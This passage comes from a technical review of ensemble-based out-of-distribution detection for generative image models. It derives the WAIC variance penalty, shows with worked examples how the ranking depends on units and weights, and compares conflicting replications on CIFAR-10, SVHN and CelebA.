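If five members all give an input a log-likelihood of −100, the log of their average likelihood is also −100. If they give −98, −99, −100, −101 and −102, the mean log-likelihood is still −100, but the log of the average likelihood rises to −99.2. Of two inputs with the same mean log-likelihood, the one that the members disagree about therefore looks more familiar, which is the opposite of what a detector needs if it treats disagreement as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution.

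The approximation breaks down once the spread exceeds a few nats, because the log of the average likelihood can't exceed the highest member's log-likelihood. If the log-likelihoods followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40 nats, the log of the average likelihood over infinitely many members would be 800 nats above the mean log-likelihood. But that average would come almost entirely from members 40 standard deviations above the mean, and no real ensemble will contain one.

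Averaging the log-likelihoods instead of the probabilities is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. If one of five members is 1,100 nats too high, the score then rises by 220 nats instead of nearly 1,100. This limits the error but doesn't use the disagreement between members.

Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, propose rejecting an input if it is atypical under any single member, which is nearly the opposite of averaging. They fitted five models to samples from a 100-dimensional mixture of 20 Gaussians, starting each from different random parameters. Each model could have represented the mixture exactly, but used only about 12 of its 20 components and filled some of the empty space between the true clusters. Only about 40% of the samples from a fitted model fell in the true distribution's typical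 set. However, the models made different mistakes, and most samples from one fell outside the typical sets of the others. Requiring all five to accept an input would therefore remove many of the errors.

Rejecting an input whenever any member rejects it increases false alarms. If each of five members rejects 5% of in-distribution inputs, together they can reject up to 25%, or about 23% if their rejections are independent. The developer can compensate by loosening the individual thresholds. The rule also can't correct an error that all the members share, because at least one member must reject an OOD input for the rule to catch it.

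### What Watanabe's criterion was for

The WAIC score subtracts the variance of the ensemble members' log-likelihoods from their mean. The subtraction comes from a criterion that Sumio Watanabe developed for a different problem, estimating from the training data alone how well a fitted Bayesian model will predict new data from the same distribution.

The model's log-likelihood on its training data overestimates its log-likelihood on new data, because the posterior gives higher probability to weights that fit the training examples. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes this bias by computing the posterior without one example x_i, scoring x_i, and repeating this for every i. With 50,000 training images, this requires computing 50,000 posteriors.

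An older shortcut, the Akaike information criterion, takes the total log-likelihood of the training data under the best-fitting parameters and subtracts the number of parameters. Its justification assumes that different parameters give different distributions. This is false for neural networks, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. Statisticians call such models singular. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, proved that a correction based on the posterior variance works for many singular models too.

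### Removing one training point

The posterior contains one likelihood factor per training example, so removing x_i means dividing by its factor:

$$p(\theta|D_{-i}) \;\propto\; \frac{p(\theta|D)}{p(x_i|\theta)}$$

Here D₋ᵢ is the training set without x_i. Weights that fitted x_i well lose probability, and weights that fitted it badly gain.

To see how far this lowers the log-likelihood of x_i, suppose that x_i leaves the training set gradually. Give it a weight w, so that its factor becomes p(x_i|θ)^w, with w = 1 for the full posterior and w = 0 for the posterior without x_i. Write l_i for log p(x_i|θ), and E_w and Var_w for the mean and variance under the posterior with weight w. Raising w by a small amount δ multiplies the probability of each θ by

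$$1 + \delta\,\big(l_i - \mathbb{E}_w[l_i]\big)$$

to first order, where subtracting the mean keeps the total probability at 1. The mean of l_i then changes by δ times the mean of l_i(l_i − E_w[l_i]), which is exactly the variance of l_i. Therefore

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_w[l_i] = \mathrm{Var}_w[l_i], \qquad \mathbb{E}_0[l_i] = \mathbb{E}_1[l_i] - \int_0^1 \mathrm{Var}_w[l_i]\,dw \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_1[l_i] - \mathrm{Var}_1[l_i]$$

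To first order, leaving out a training example lowers its mean log-likelihood by the posterior variance of that log-likelihood. The approximation is good if the variance barely changes as the example's weight w falls from 1 to 0. *Posterior covariance information criterion for arbitrary loss functions* (Iba and Yano, 2022) derives the same result for a general loss, with a covariance in place of the variance. The next term in its expansion involves the third central moment, a measure of skewness.

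A small example, with 100 measurements from a Gaussian of known variance 1 and a flat prior on its unknown mean, shows how accurate this is. For a measurement one unit from the sample average, the posterior variance of its log-likelihood is 0.01005, and removing that measurement from the data lowers its posterior mean log-likelihood by 0.01020. The variances for all 100 measurements sum to about 1, the number of unknown parameters. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) states more generally that, for a linear model with normal errors of known variance, flat priors and plenty of data, the total penalty is approximately the number of parameters, as in Akaike's criterion.

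### Watanabe's score and Choi's score

Watanabe's 2010 criterion corrects the averaged likelihood, whereas the derivation above corrects the mean log-likelihood. The averaged version needs one more step. Using the division by p(x_i|θ), the predictive probability of x_i without x_i in the training set is

$$p(x_i|D_{-i}) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[1/p(x_i|\theta)\big]}$$

where E without a subscript is the average over the full posterior. This is the harmonic mean of the likelihoods. Write μ for the posterior mean of l_i, and κ₂, κ₃ and κ₄ for its second, third and fourth cumulants. The second cumulant is the variance, and the higher ones describe skewness and the weight of the tails. Then

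$$\log \mathbb{E}[p(x_i|\theta)] = \mu + \frac{\kappa_2}{2} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6} + \frac{\kappa_4}{24} + \dots$$

$$\log p(x_i|D_{-i}) = \mu - \frac{\kappa_2}{2} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6} - \frac{\kappa_4}{24} + \dots$$

The difference between the two lines is κ₂ + κ₄/12 plus higher-order terms. Subtracting the variance from the log of the averaged likelihood therefore gives the leave-one-out score, with an error that starts at the fourth cumulant. Under Watanabe's conditions, this error shrinks in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of training examples.

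The score that Choi and colleagues introduced for OOD detection starts from the mean instead:

| Version | Score for an input x | When the spread is small |
|---|---|---|
| Watanabe (2010) | log p̄(x) − v(x) | l̄(x) − v(x)/2 |
| Choi and colleagues | l̄(x) − v(x) | l̄(x) − v(x) |

Choi and colleagues acknowledge the difference in a footnote. The mean log-likelihood measures what Watanabe calls the Gibbs loss, which is the expected loss from predicting with one model drawn at random from the posterior. The averaged likelihood measures the Bayes loss, which is the loss from predicting with all the models together. Watanabe's *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) is a precedent for their choice. It defines a criterion for each loss and proves that the gap between training and test performance is asymptotically the same for both, so the same penalty can correct either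 loss.

The sign and scale also vary. Watanabe's criterion is a loss averaged over the training set, so lower values are better. Some statisticians instead multiply the total corrected log-likelihood by −2. In the OOD literature, the score is the corrected log-likelihood itself, so a low value suggests that an input is out-of-distribution.

The 2013 paper describes a second penalty for the criterion, equal to twice the gap between the log of the averaged likelihood and the mean log-likelihood. For small spreads this gap is about half the variance, so the two penalties nearly agree. For large spreads they differ greatly, because the variance grows with the square of the spread, while the second penalty is at most twice the distance from the mean log-likelihood to the highest member's. The paper recommends the variance because it gives results closer to cross-validation, but that advice concerns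 ordinary statistical models, whose spreads are far smaller than those of image models.

### When the variance is too large

Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, found in simulations that WAIC becomes unreliable once the posterior variance of any single example's log-likelihood exceeds 0.4, a standard deviation of only 0.63 nats.

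One test used the estimated effects of a coaching programme in eight schools, multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 4 with the standard errors kept fixed. Larger factors made the schools differ more from one another. The criterion matched exact cross-validation at small factors but failed at larger ones, because leaving out a school then changed the posterior too much for an expansion around the full posterior to be accurate.

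The same failure occurs in the Gaussian example with ten measurements instead of 100. When one measurement is three units from the average, the variance is 0.905, but removing that measurement lowers its mean log-likelihood by 1.061.

Large image models are probably well outside the safe range. If a network with 10 million parameters behaved like a regular model, its variances would sum to about 10 million. With 50,000 training images, the average would be 200 per image, which is 500 times the limit. The true total may be much smaller, because networks are singular and priors constrain their weights. But it would have to be below 20,000 for even the average image to meet the limit.

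Computing the harmonic mean directly avoids the expansion, but Vehtari and Bockting (2026) explain in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* that the smallest likelihoods dominate the mean. A few posterior samples under which the example is very unlikely get enormous weights, and the variance of the weights can be infinite. This tends to happen with influential examples, whose removal changes the posterior a lot. Statisticians smooth the largest weights and use a diagnostic to check whether the result is still unreliable. If it is, they can refit the model without the example. An outlier can bias even the refitted estimate, because samples from the new posterior may miss the few parameter values that fit the outlier.

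Summing over the training set also helps the original criterion, because errors for individual examples partly cancel. According to the 2013 paper, such corrections are at best right on average and may be wrong in a given case. An OOD detector judges each input from a single variance, often estimated from five members, so there is no sum in which errors could cancel.

### A new input has no optimism to correct

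The larger difficulty is that subtracting the variance corrects for an advantage that only training images have. A training image has already pulled the posterior towards weights that suit it, but a detector's inputs were never in the training set. If the members are posterior samples, a new image's mean log-likelihood already estimates the quantity that the correction is meant to recover, so subtracting the variance makes the estimate too low.

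Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato also point out that the theory assumes training and test data come from one fixed distribution. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the OOD inputs the score is supposed to catch.

For a new input x, the same derivation, run from w = 0 to w = 1, shows that adding x to the training set would raise x's mean log-likelihood by about the variance v(x). A large increase is plausible for an unfamiliar image and unlikely for one that resembles thousands of training images. This supports using the variance as evidence of unfamiliarity, but it doesn't determine how to weigh it against the mean.

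It also assumes that the members are posterior samples. Choi and colleagues use independently trained models instead, arguing that stochastic gradient descent draws approximately from a posterior. Watanabe warned that his criterion and cross-validation may differ if the posterior approximation is poor. Independently trained models can also differ because they started from different initial parameters, and the variance of their log-likelihoods then has no fixed relation to what the model would learn from x.

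The WAIC score is therefore best read as a heuristic with a free weight λ:

$$S_\lambda(x) = \bar l(x) - \lambda\, v(x)$$

With λ = 0 the score is the mean log-likelihood, and with a very large λ it ranks inputs by variance alone. Choi and colleagues set λ to 1, following Watanabe. They argue that the penalty makes the score robust because it lowers the score of inputs whose likelihood depends heavily on which parameters are sampled from the posterior. That is a reasonable aim, but it would justify a weight of 0.5 or 5 just as well. A developer without OOD examples has no direct way to tune λ.

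The penalty doesn't correct for typicality either. For an ensemble of Gaussians that differ slightly in their means, the variance is smallest at the centre and grows with distance. The score is therefore highest at the centre, which in high dimensions lies far outside the typical set. Choi and colleagues showed this with toy ensembles of ten Gaussians. They expected the score to fail on house numbers for the same reason, but it succeeded in their image experiments.

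### Two inputs, five members

Suppose five members score two colour images of 32×32 pixels as follows, in nats:

| Input | Members' log-likelihoods | Mean | Variance (divisor M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7200, −7203, −7198, −7201, −7198 | −7200 | 3.6 |
| B | −6100, −6160, −6040, −6120, −6080 | −6100 | 1600 |

The members agree closely about A. They give B much higher likelihoods but differ by up to 120 nats. This is the pattern that the WAIC score is meant to catch, with A as an ordinary training-like image and B as an unfamiliar image that happens to be easy to predict. The ways of combining the members give these results:

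| Score | A | B | More anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | −7200.0 | −6100.0 | A |
| Log of the averaged likelihood | −7198.8 | −6041.6 | A |
| Log of the harmonic mean | −7201.6 | −6158.4 | A |
| Mean minus half the variance | −7201.8 | −6900.0 | A |
| Mean minus twice the gap | −7202.4 | −6216.8 | A |
| Watanabe's form | −7202.4 | −7641.6 | B |
| WAIC score | −7203.6 | −7700.0 | B |

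For A, all the scores are within 5 nats of each other, as the theory predicts for small spreads. For B, they range from −6,042 to −7,700, and whether B is flagged as out-of-distribution depends on the formula. The approximation l̄ + v/2 gives −7,198.2 for A, close to the true −7,198.8. For B, it gives −5,300, which is 742 nats too high.

The WAIC score rejects B although all five members assign B a log-likelihood more than 1,000 nats above A's. B's score is 1,540 nats below the lowest log-likelihood from any member. The harmonic mean, which the variance penalty was designed to approximate, would accept B. With five members, the harmonic mean is a crude estimate because the member at −6,160 determines it almost completely. But if B's log-likelihoods followed a normal distribution with mean −6,100 and variance 1,600, the exact value would be −6,900, and B would still pass.

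The rejection depends on the weight, because B scores below A only if λ is above 0.69. Choi's choice of 1 happens to be high enough. If B really is OOD, the large penalty gives the right answer, but the derivation from cross-validation isn't the reason it does.

The variance estimate is also unreliable when the ensemble has few members. Suppose B's true variance is 1,600 and a developer trains five new members. If the log-likelihoods are normally distributed, the variance estimated with divisor M will be too small to push B below A in about half of such ensembles. With divisor M − 1, this happens in about 40% of them.

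### The score depends on the unit

Switching from nats to bits per dimension can change the WAIC ranking. Dividing every log-likelihood by a constant c divides the mean by c but the variance by c²:

$$\frac{\bar l(x)}{c} - \frac{v(x)}{c^2} = \frac{1}{c}\left(\bar l(x) - \frac{v(x)}{c}\right)$$

The factor 1/c in front doesn't affect the ranking. The one inside the brackets does, because it changes the weight λ from 1 to 1/c. For inputs A and B, c is about 2,129 when converting to bits per dimension. (The figures below have their sign reversed to keep high values familiar.)

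| Unit | Weight on the variance in nats | WAIC score of A | WAIC score of B | More anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nats | 1 | −7203.6 | −7700.0 | B |
| Bits | 1.44 | −10,394.9 | −12,130.6 | B |
| Bits per dimension, sign reversed | 0.00047 | −3.381 | −2.865 | A |

In bits per dimension, B's variance is only about 0.00035, so the penalty almost disappears and the score has nearly the same value as the mean log-likelihood, and the same faults. A program that works with ordinary bits per dimension, where low values indicate familiar inputs, must also add the variance instead of subtracting it.

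Watanabe's derivation determines the unit for its original purpose. It relies on the likelihood being e raised to the log-likelihood of one complete training example, so the weight of 1 is correct only in nats per image. That argument doesn't apply to a new input, so both the unit and the weight have to be chosen.

Some changes of scale are harmless. For example, rescaling pixel values from the range 0–256 to 0–1 adds about 17,000 nats to the log-density that each member assigns to any 32×32 colour image. Adding this constant doesn't change the variance between members, so all the scores shift by the same amount.

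A weight that works at one image resolution may not work at another, even if the unit of log-likelihood stays fixed. If an image has four times as many pixels and each member's log-likelihood grows fourfold, the mean also grows fourfold but the variance grows sixteenfold, so a weight of 1 penalises disagreement four times as heavily relative to the mean. If the members' differences were instead independent from one part of the image to another, the variance would grow only fourfold and the relative penalty would stay the same.

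The standard deviation scales like the mean, so using it in place of the variance removes the dependence on units. Glazunov and Zarras use the standard deviation on its own as a score. Subtracting k standard deviations from the mean would rank images identically in nats and in bits per dimension, but k would still be a free choice. Rejecting B in the example would require a k of about 29.

Later experiments with the WAIC score have not always matched the original results. WAIC scores are hard to compare across papers when the unit isn't reported, but no study has shown that a difference in units explains a failed replication. Bomatter and colleagues found that the variances of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images overlapped heavily in their flow-matching ensemble. A difference in units can't explain this overlap, because changing the unit multiplies all the variances by the same factor.

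## Tests of the WAIC score on images

In 2018 Choi and colleagues reported that the WAIC score perfectly separates house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. Three other groups have since trained their own five-member ensembles, and the score failed on that pair of datasets for all three. The reason for the difference is still unknown.

### The original experiment

Choi and colleagues trained five Glows on CIFAR-10 and five VAEs on each of MNIST and FashionMNIST. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN, a single Glow had an AUROC of 0.075, while the WAIC score of all five Glows had an AUROC of 1.000. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CelebA, the AUROC was 0.756 with a single Glow and 0.997 with WAIC.

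A small disagreement among the ensemble members can cause such a reversal. In the 2018 measurements by Nalisnick's group, the average log-likelihood of house numbers was about 2,290 nats higher than that of CIFAR-10. This lead disappears from the WAIC score if the variance is also 2,290 higher on house numbers. If the members agreed perfectly about CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 48 nats on house numbers, or 0.022 bits per dimension, would be enough, because 48² is about 2,300. Separating the two datasets completely would take more disagreement, since log-likelihoods also vary within each dataset, but small differences between training runs could still determine the outcome.

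WAIC's performance at detecting flipped images stayed near chance. A mirrored photograph of a car still looks ordinary, so there is little to detect. A person can easily spot an upside-down car, but flipping an image barely changes how each pixel relates to its neighbours, and a Glow's likelihood mostly measures those relationships.

The ensemble was barely better than a single VAE at detecting credit-card fraud. In *Generative Ensembles for Robust Anomaly Detection*, the first version of the paper, Choi and Jang (2018) trained VAEs only on normal transactions and tested them on 492 frauds and 492 normal transactions. One VAE had an AUROC of 0.946, and the ensemble had 0.947. At a true-positive rate of 95%, the ensemble lowered the false-positive rate from 15.7% to 15.2%, a difference of two or three transactions. A classifier trained with examples of fraud had an AUROC of 0.991.

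### Clothing, noise and an attack on one member

The first version also contains results that are much less favourable to the score. On FashionMNIST, Choi and Jang found that WAIC was worse than a single VAE on almost every kind of OOD image:

| OOD images (VAEs trained on FashionMNIST) | AUROC, one VAE | AUROC, WAIC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.404 | 0.142 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets) | 0.550 | 0.465 |
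| notMNIST (printed letters in many fonts) | 0.953 | 0.809 |
| Uniform noise | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Noise altered to fool one member | 0.000 | 0.993 |

The two plain-noise results are striking because noise should be the easiest thing to detect, and a single VAE detected it perfectly. The VAEs gave noise log-likelihoods of around −300 nats or below, with little variance between models. Clothing got about −230 nats with much more variance. If noise got −300 nats with no variance, an item of clothing at −230 would look more anomalous than the noise once its variance exceeded 70, which is a standard deviation of only 8.4 nats. Choi and Jang suspected that models differing only in their random seed were too similar, and hoped that a better way of making them differ would solve the problem.

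The last row shows an error that an ensemble is well suited to catch. Choi and Jang changed the pixels of Gaussian noise to raise its likelihood under one member. That member assigned the noise a higher likelihood than any clothing image, but the other members did not, so the variance made the noise detectable. The same attack failed against the MNIST ensemble, where WAIC scored 1.000. Choi and Jang conceded that an attacker who searched over the whole ensemble could plausibly find inputs with a high likelihood and a low variance.

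They blamed the poor FashionMNIST results on posterior collapse, in which a VAE's decoder learns to ignore the hidden vector. As evidence, they pointed to blurry reconstructions that had little to do with the input. They also found that the KL term of the VAE's loss scored 0.971 against MNIST digits on its own, so the encoder had evidently learned something that the likelihood did not reflect.

For the final version, Choi and colleagues retrained these VAEs with the weight on the KL term reduced to 0.1, which reduces the penalty for passing information through the hidden vector. WAIC then reached 0.766 against MNIST, up from 0.142 but far from the perfect score on house numbers. Part of the evidence for posterior collapse was poor detection on the OOD datasets, which a developer without OOD examples could not have observed.

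### A success without an explanation

In the final version of *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi and colleagues wrote that the variance penalty doesn't correct for typicality, so WAIC shouldn't work on house numbers. They presented its success there as a puzzle for others to solve, and the title refers to that puzzle.

Choi and colleagues also tested typicality more directly. If a flow's vectors for training images followed a standard Gaussian, nearly all of them would lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 from the origin, and an image whose vector lay at a different distance would be suspect. Choi and colleagues noted a weakness in this test: training does not guarantee Gaussian vectors. According to a 2019 paper on typicality by Nalisnick and colleagues, Choi's group considered typicality as an explanation but decided that it was not crucial.

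Nalisnick's group applied its own version of the distance test to small batches of images. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, this test flagged 9% of pairs of house-number images, while a test based on how far the pair's average log-likelihood was from the training average flagged 42%. With batches of 25, the figures were 35% and 100%. The distance from the origin was therefore much less useful for detecting house numbers than the full log-likelihood, and it doesn't explain a perfect AUROC on single images.

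### Two attempts to repeat it with Glow

In the same 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glows on CIFAR-10 and plotted the WAIC scores. In the original plot, house numbers had lower and more widely scattered scores than CIFAR-10 images. In the new plot, the house numbers' scores overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 images or were higher, so the score could not identify them as OOD. The paper gives no AUROC for this experiment.

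Nalisnick's group identified two differences in training, neither of which affected the result. Choi's group had used the Adam optimiser, while Nalisnick's had used RMSprop, and Choi's had stopped training early based on a validation set. Nalisnick's group left WAIC out of their comparison of detectors because they could not reproduce it, and added that nobody had a rigorous argument for why it should measure how well an input fits a model.

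Morningstar and colleagues ran a much broader test in 2020. Alexander Alemi, one of the three authors of the final WAIC paper, was also an author of this one. The group trained five models on each of five datasets and computed every detector's score from the same models, so differences between detectors could not come from differences in training. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, their results table gives WAIC an AUROC of 0.143, compared with 0.064 for the likelihood alone. (A sentence in the text gives 0.06 for WAIC, which matches the table's figure for the likelihood, so 0.143 is probably the correct one.)

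WAIC helped on some other pairs of datasets. With ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels as the OOD data, it raised the AUROC of the CIFAR-10 models from 0.794 to 0.870. Choi and Jang had also seen an improvement on this pair, from 0.938 to 0.956. The AUROC stayed close to chance for CIFAR-100 (0.532) and for flipped CIFAR-10 images. Morningstar's group looked at the images that WAIC rated most anomalous and thought it was picking out irregular colours.

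With models trained on SVHN, which Choi and colleagues had not tried, WAIC detected CIFAR-10 images less well than the likelihood alone, with an AUROC of 0.802 compared with 0.990. This is the more worrying result because a developer who adopted WAIC to fix the failure on house numbers would worsen a detector that already worked. Morningstar's group ranked the methods on every pair of datasets, and the likelihood had a better average rank (2.2) than WAIC (3.06).

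Morningstar's VAEs gave different results from Choi's. When they were trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the design of the VAE mattered far more than whether there was one VAE or five. The likelihood alone scored 0.931 and WAIC scored 0.950, so the ensemble added only 0.019, while the single-model score was more than 0.5 higher than in Choi and Jang's first version. Morningstar's VAEs had only two hidden dimensions and a different output distribution for clothing, and their training started with a heavy weight on the KL term that shrank over time. With more hidden dimensions, the competing detectors did substantially worse.

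The noise problem also reappeared in a milder form. WAIC scored 0.852 on Gaussian noise and 0.878 on uniform noise, while the likelihood alone was almost perfect on both.

### A test with flow matching

In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues tested WAIC with flow-matching models. For each of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, they used an ensemble of five models with different initial weights, as in the original method. Training one model took about 20 hours. The table compares their results with the earlier ones, which also came from five-model ensembles.

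| Study | Model | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, likelihood alone | AUROC, WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| Choi and colleagues | Glow | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| Nalisnick and colleagues | Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | not given | not given; SVHN scores as high or higher |
| Morningstar and colleagues | Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.143 |
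| Morningstar and colleagues | Glow | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.928 |
| Morningstar and colleagues | Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.802 |
| Morningstar and colleagues | Glow | SVHN | CelebA | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| Morningstar and colleagues | Glow | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.507 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.332 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.450 |
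| Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.745 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.736 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.609 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.449 |

In five of Bomatter's six pairs, WAIC moved the AUROC towards 0.5, improving results that were below chance and worsening those above it. The exception, CIFAR-10 against CelebA, started almost exactly at chance. Adding random numbers that are unrelated to whether an image is OOD to a score would also move its AUROC towards 0.5, because the ranking would become more random. The results are therefore roughly what one would expect if the variance contained little information about which images were OOD, so the rise from 0.105 to 0.332 on house numbers may not be evidence that WAIC partially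 works.

This explanation also fits the finding by Bomatter's group that the variances of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images overlap heavily. The group suggested that flow-matching models produce more stable likelihoods than Glow, but did not train its own Glow models to test this.

The noise explanation fits Morningstar's Glows less well. WAIC moved the results for CIFAR-10 against ImageNet and CelebA further above chance, so the variance probably contained some useful information there. But both groups saw a large drop in performance when they trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. This is the best-supported finding about WAIC on these datasets, because two different kinds of model gave the same result.

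The CelebA results are harder to compare because the single-model AUROC varies widely between tests. With models trained on CIFAR-10, it was 0.997 in Choi and Jang's first version, 0.756 in their final version, 0.914 in Morningstar's test and 0.496 with flow matching. Resizing may explain some of the variation. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the CelebA photographs because enlarging the CIFAR-10 images would blur them, and a detector can easily pick up the blur. They cite a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on this pair fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank the larger images instead of enlarging the smaller ones.

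### Possible reasons for the conflict

Only the optimiser and early stopping have been tested directly as explanations, both by Nalisnick's group. The published figures make some others less likely.

**Flow matching.** Stable likelihoods might explain Bomatter's result, but they can't explain the two failures with Glow.

A WAIC score computed in bits per dimension should give nearly the same AUROC as the mean log-likelihood. Morningstar's and Bomatter's WAIC results are far from their likelihood results (0.802 against 0.990, for example), so neither group can have made the mistake of using these units. The mistake is harder to rule out for Nalisnick's plot, because house numbers would also score higher than CIFAR-10 images in bits per dimension.

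Choi and Jang reported that their ensemble averaged about 3.5 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and that its samples didn't look like recognisable objects. They took this as a hopeful sign that weak models might be enough for OOD detection. Weak models may also disagree more with each other. However, the Glow that Nalisnick's group trained in 2018 fitted about equally well, at 3.46 bits per dimension, and the group's 2019 ensemble followed that model's specifications.

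**Length of training.** Choi's group trained its final Glows for 200,000 steps. Nalisnick's group trained its Glows for 100,000 steps, which is about 64 passes through the training set with its batches of 32 images. Morningstar's group trained its Glows for 250 passes, and Bomatter's group trained its models for about 1,400. WAIC failed for the models of Nalisnick, Morningstar and Bomatter, although these also differed in other ways. No group varied only the length of training.

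The effects of other differences are unresolved. Morningstar's Glows had normalisation layers and Nalisnick's did not. Morningstar's group also penalised large weights because it found that its models otherwise memorised the training images to an extreme degree. This penalty could also make the ensemble members more alike, but the paper doesn't compare WAIC with and without it.

Chance could also explain why the results differ. Each study gives one WAIC result per pair of datasets, from one set of five models, so one unusual model could decide the outcome. Suppose each Glow shifts the log-likelihoods of all house numbers by its own random amount, drawn from a normal distribution, and the Glows agree about CIFAR-10. If the standard deviation of the shifts is 48 nats, the measured variance will exceed the 2,290 needed to cancel the house numbers' average lead over CIFAR-10 in only about 29%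 of five-member ensembles. At 100 nats, it will do so in about 89%. One success and two failures among three Glow ensembles would be unremarkable if the true standard deviation were near 48 nats, although a perfect AUROC would need a variance larger than 2,290.

Bomatter and colleagues give narrow confidence intervals, such as 0.326 to 0.338 for WAIC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They computed these by resampling the test images 10,000 times, so the intervals reflect how much the result depends on the choice of images, but not how much it would change with five new models. Training 20 or 30 Glows and computing WAIC for many groups of five would measure this second source of variation, and would be practical with 32×32 images.

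Like WAIC, likelihood ratios give results that depend on the model. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) subtracts the log-likelihood of a second model, trained on corrupted images, to remove the influence of the background. With PixelCNN++, this raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.095 to 0.931. When Morningstar and colleagues applied the method to Glow, it scored 0.064, no better than the likelihood alone. They thought the method might need a model that splits an image's likelihood pixel by pixel, as autoregressive models do.

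### Partial successes and repeated figures

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) reported more favourable results for WAIC, which it used as a baseline with RealNVP, a VAE and PixelCNN++. WAIC detected OOD images better than the log-likelihood did, but the improvement varied by model. On FashionMNIST, for example, it helped the VAE more than RealNVP. These results support the view that the variance is sometimes informative, but they don't reproduce a perfect score on house numbers.

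Ardywibowo and colleagues reported their good results with an ensemble of different architectures, so those results don't test the original method. They are consistent with Choi and Jang's suspicion that the members are too similar when only the random seed changes.

Later papers can make the original result look better supported than it is. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) lists WAIC at 0.766 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, 0.796 for FashionMNIST against Omniglot, and 1.000 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) also lists 0.766 and 1.000. These figures match Choi's to three decimal places, so they are almost certainly copied from the 2018 results and add no new evidence. The 2021 paper uses them to conclude that ensemble methods can do better than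 its own method on colour images. Studies of Bayesian autoencoders made new measurements of WAIC, as a baseline for scores that ignore the mean and use only the disagreement between ensemble members.

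## Scores that use only the disagreement between members

In the WAIC score, the mean log-likelihood can outweigh the variance, even though the likelihood's failures are the reason a new score was needed. Two groups working with Bayesian VAEs dropped the mean and ranked inputs only by how much the members disagree. Both report far better detection than with WAIC. A third group, using similar models, found that WAIC did better on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the best-known case where likelihood fails.

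### Why drop the mean

Log-likelihoods can differ by hundreds of nats between two ordinary images because one is harder to predict. Suppose the mean log-likelihood has the same average on in-distribution and OOD data, with a standard deviation of 500 nats within each. Suppose also that the members' variance is 100 on every OOD image and zero on every in-distribution image. The variance alone then separates the two perfectly, but the WAIC score has an AUROC of only 0.56, because a penalty of 100 is small next to a standard deviation of 500.

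Glazunov and Zarras attribute WAIC's weak results to the wide range of likelihoods, which leaves the members' disagreement with less influence on the score. They report that likelihoods vary at least twice as much for FashionMNIST as for MNIST, and argue that more complex training data generally widens the range. Ranking by variance alone also removes the need to choose the weight λ.

A score that uses only disagreement can miss an OOD input when every member gives it a low likelihood. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato point out that perfect density estimators would all give OOD inputs low likelihoods. The score would then treat those inputs as in-distribution. Choi and Jang's VAEs came close to this on plain noise, which got very low likelihoods with little variance.

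### The disagreement score

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato turn the members' likelihoods for an input x into weights that add up to 1, and take the reciprocal of the sum of their squares:

$$w_m = \frac{e^{l_m(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{l_k(x)}}, \qquad \mathrm{ESS}(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m^2}$$

If all M members agree, every weight is 1/M and the score is M. If one member gives x a far higher likelihood than the others do, its weight is almost 1 and so is the score. Low scores suggest that the input is OOD. (A computer cannot store a number as small as e^−7200, so a program first subtracts the highest log-likelihood from all of them, which leaves the weights unchanged.)

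The five members in the earlier example scored an image at −7200, −7203, −7198, −7201 and −7198, which gives them weights of 0.062, 0.003, 0.456, 0.023 and 0.456. The squares of these weights add up to 0.421, so the score is 1/0.421, or about 2.4 out of a maximum of 5. Differences of a few nats between log-likelihoods near −7200 are enough to reduce the score to about half its maximum.

The formula comes from importance sampling, which estimates averages over one distribution by weighting samples from another. The members are samples from the posterior p(θ|D). Adding x to the training data would change this posterior by Bayes' rule:

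$$p(\theta|D,x) = \frac{p(x|\theta)}{p(x|D)}\; p(\theta|D)$$

The existing members can represent the updated posterior if each is weighted by the likelihood it gives to x. Normalising these likelihoods gives the weights w_m. The effective sample size is the number of independent samples from the updated posterior that would estimate an average as precisely as the M weighted members do. A value near M means that x would barely change the posterior, while a value near 1 means that x would change it so much that one member has almost all the weight.

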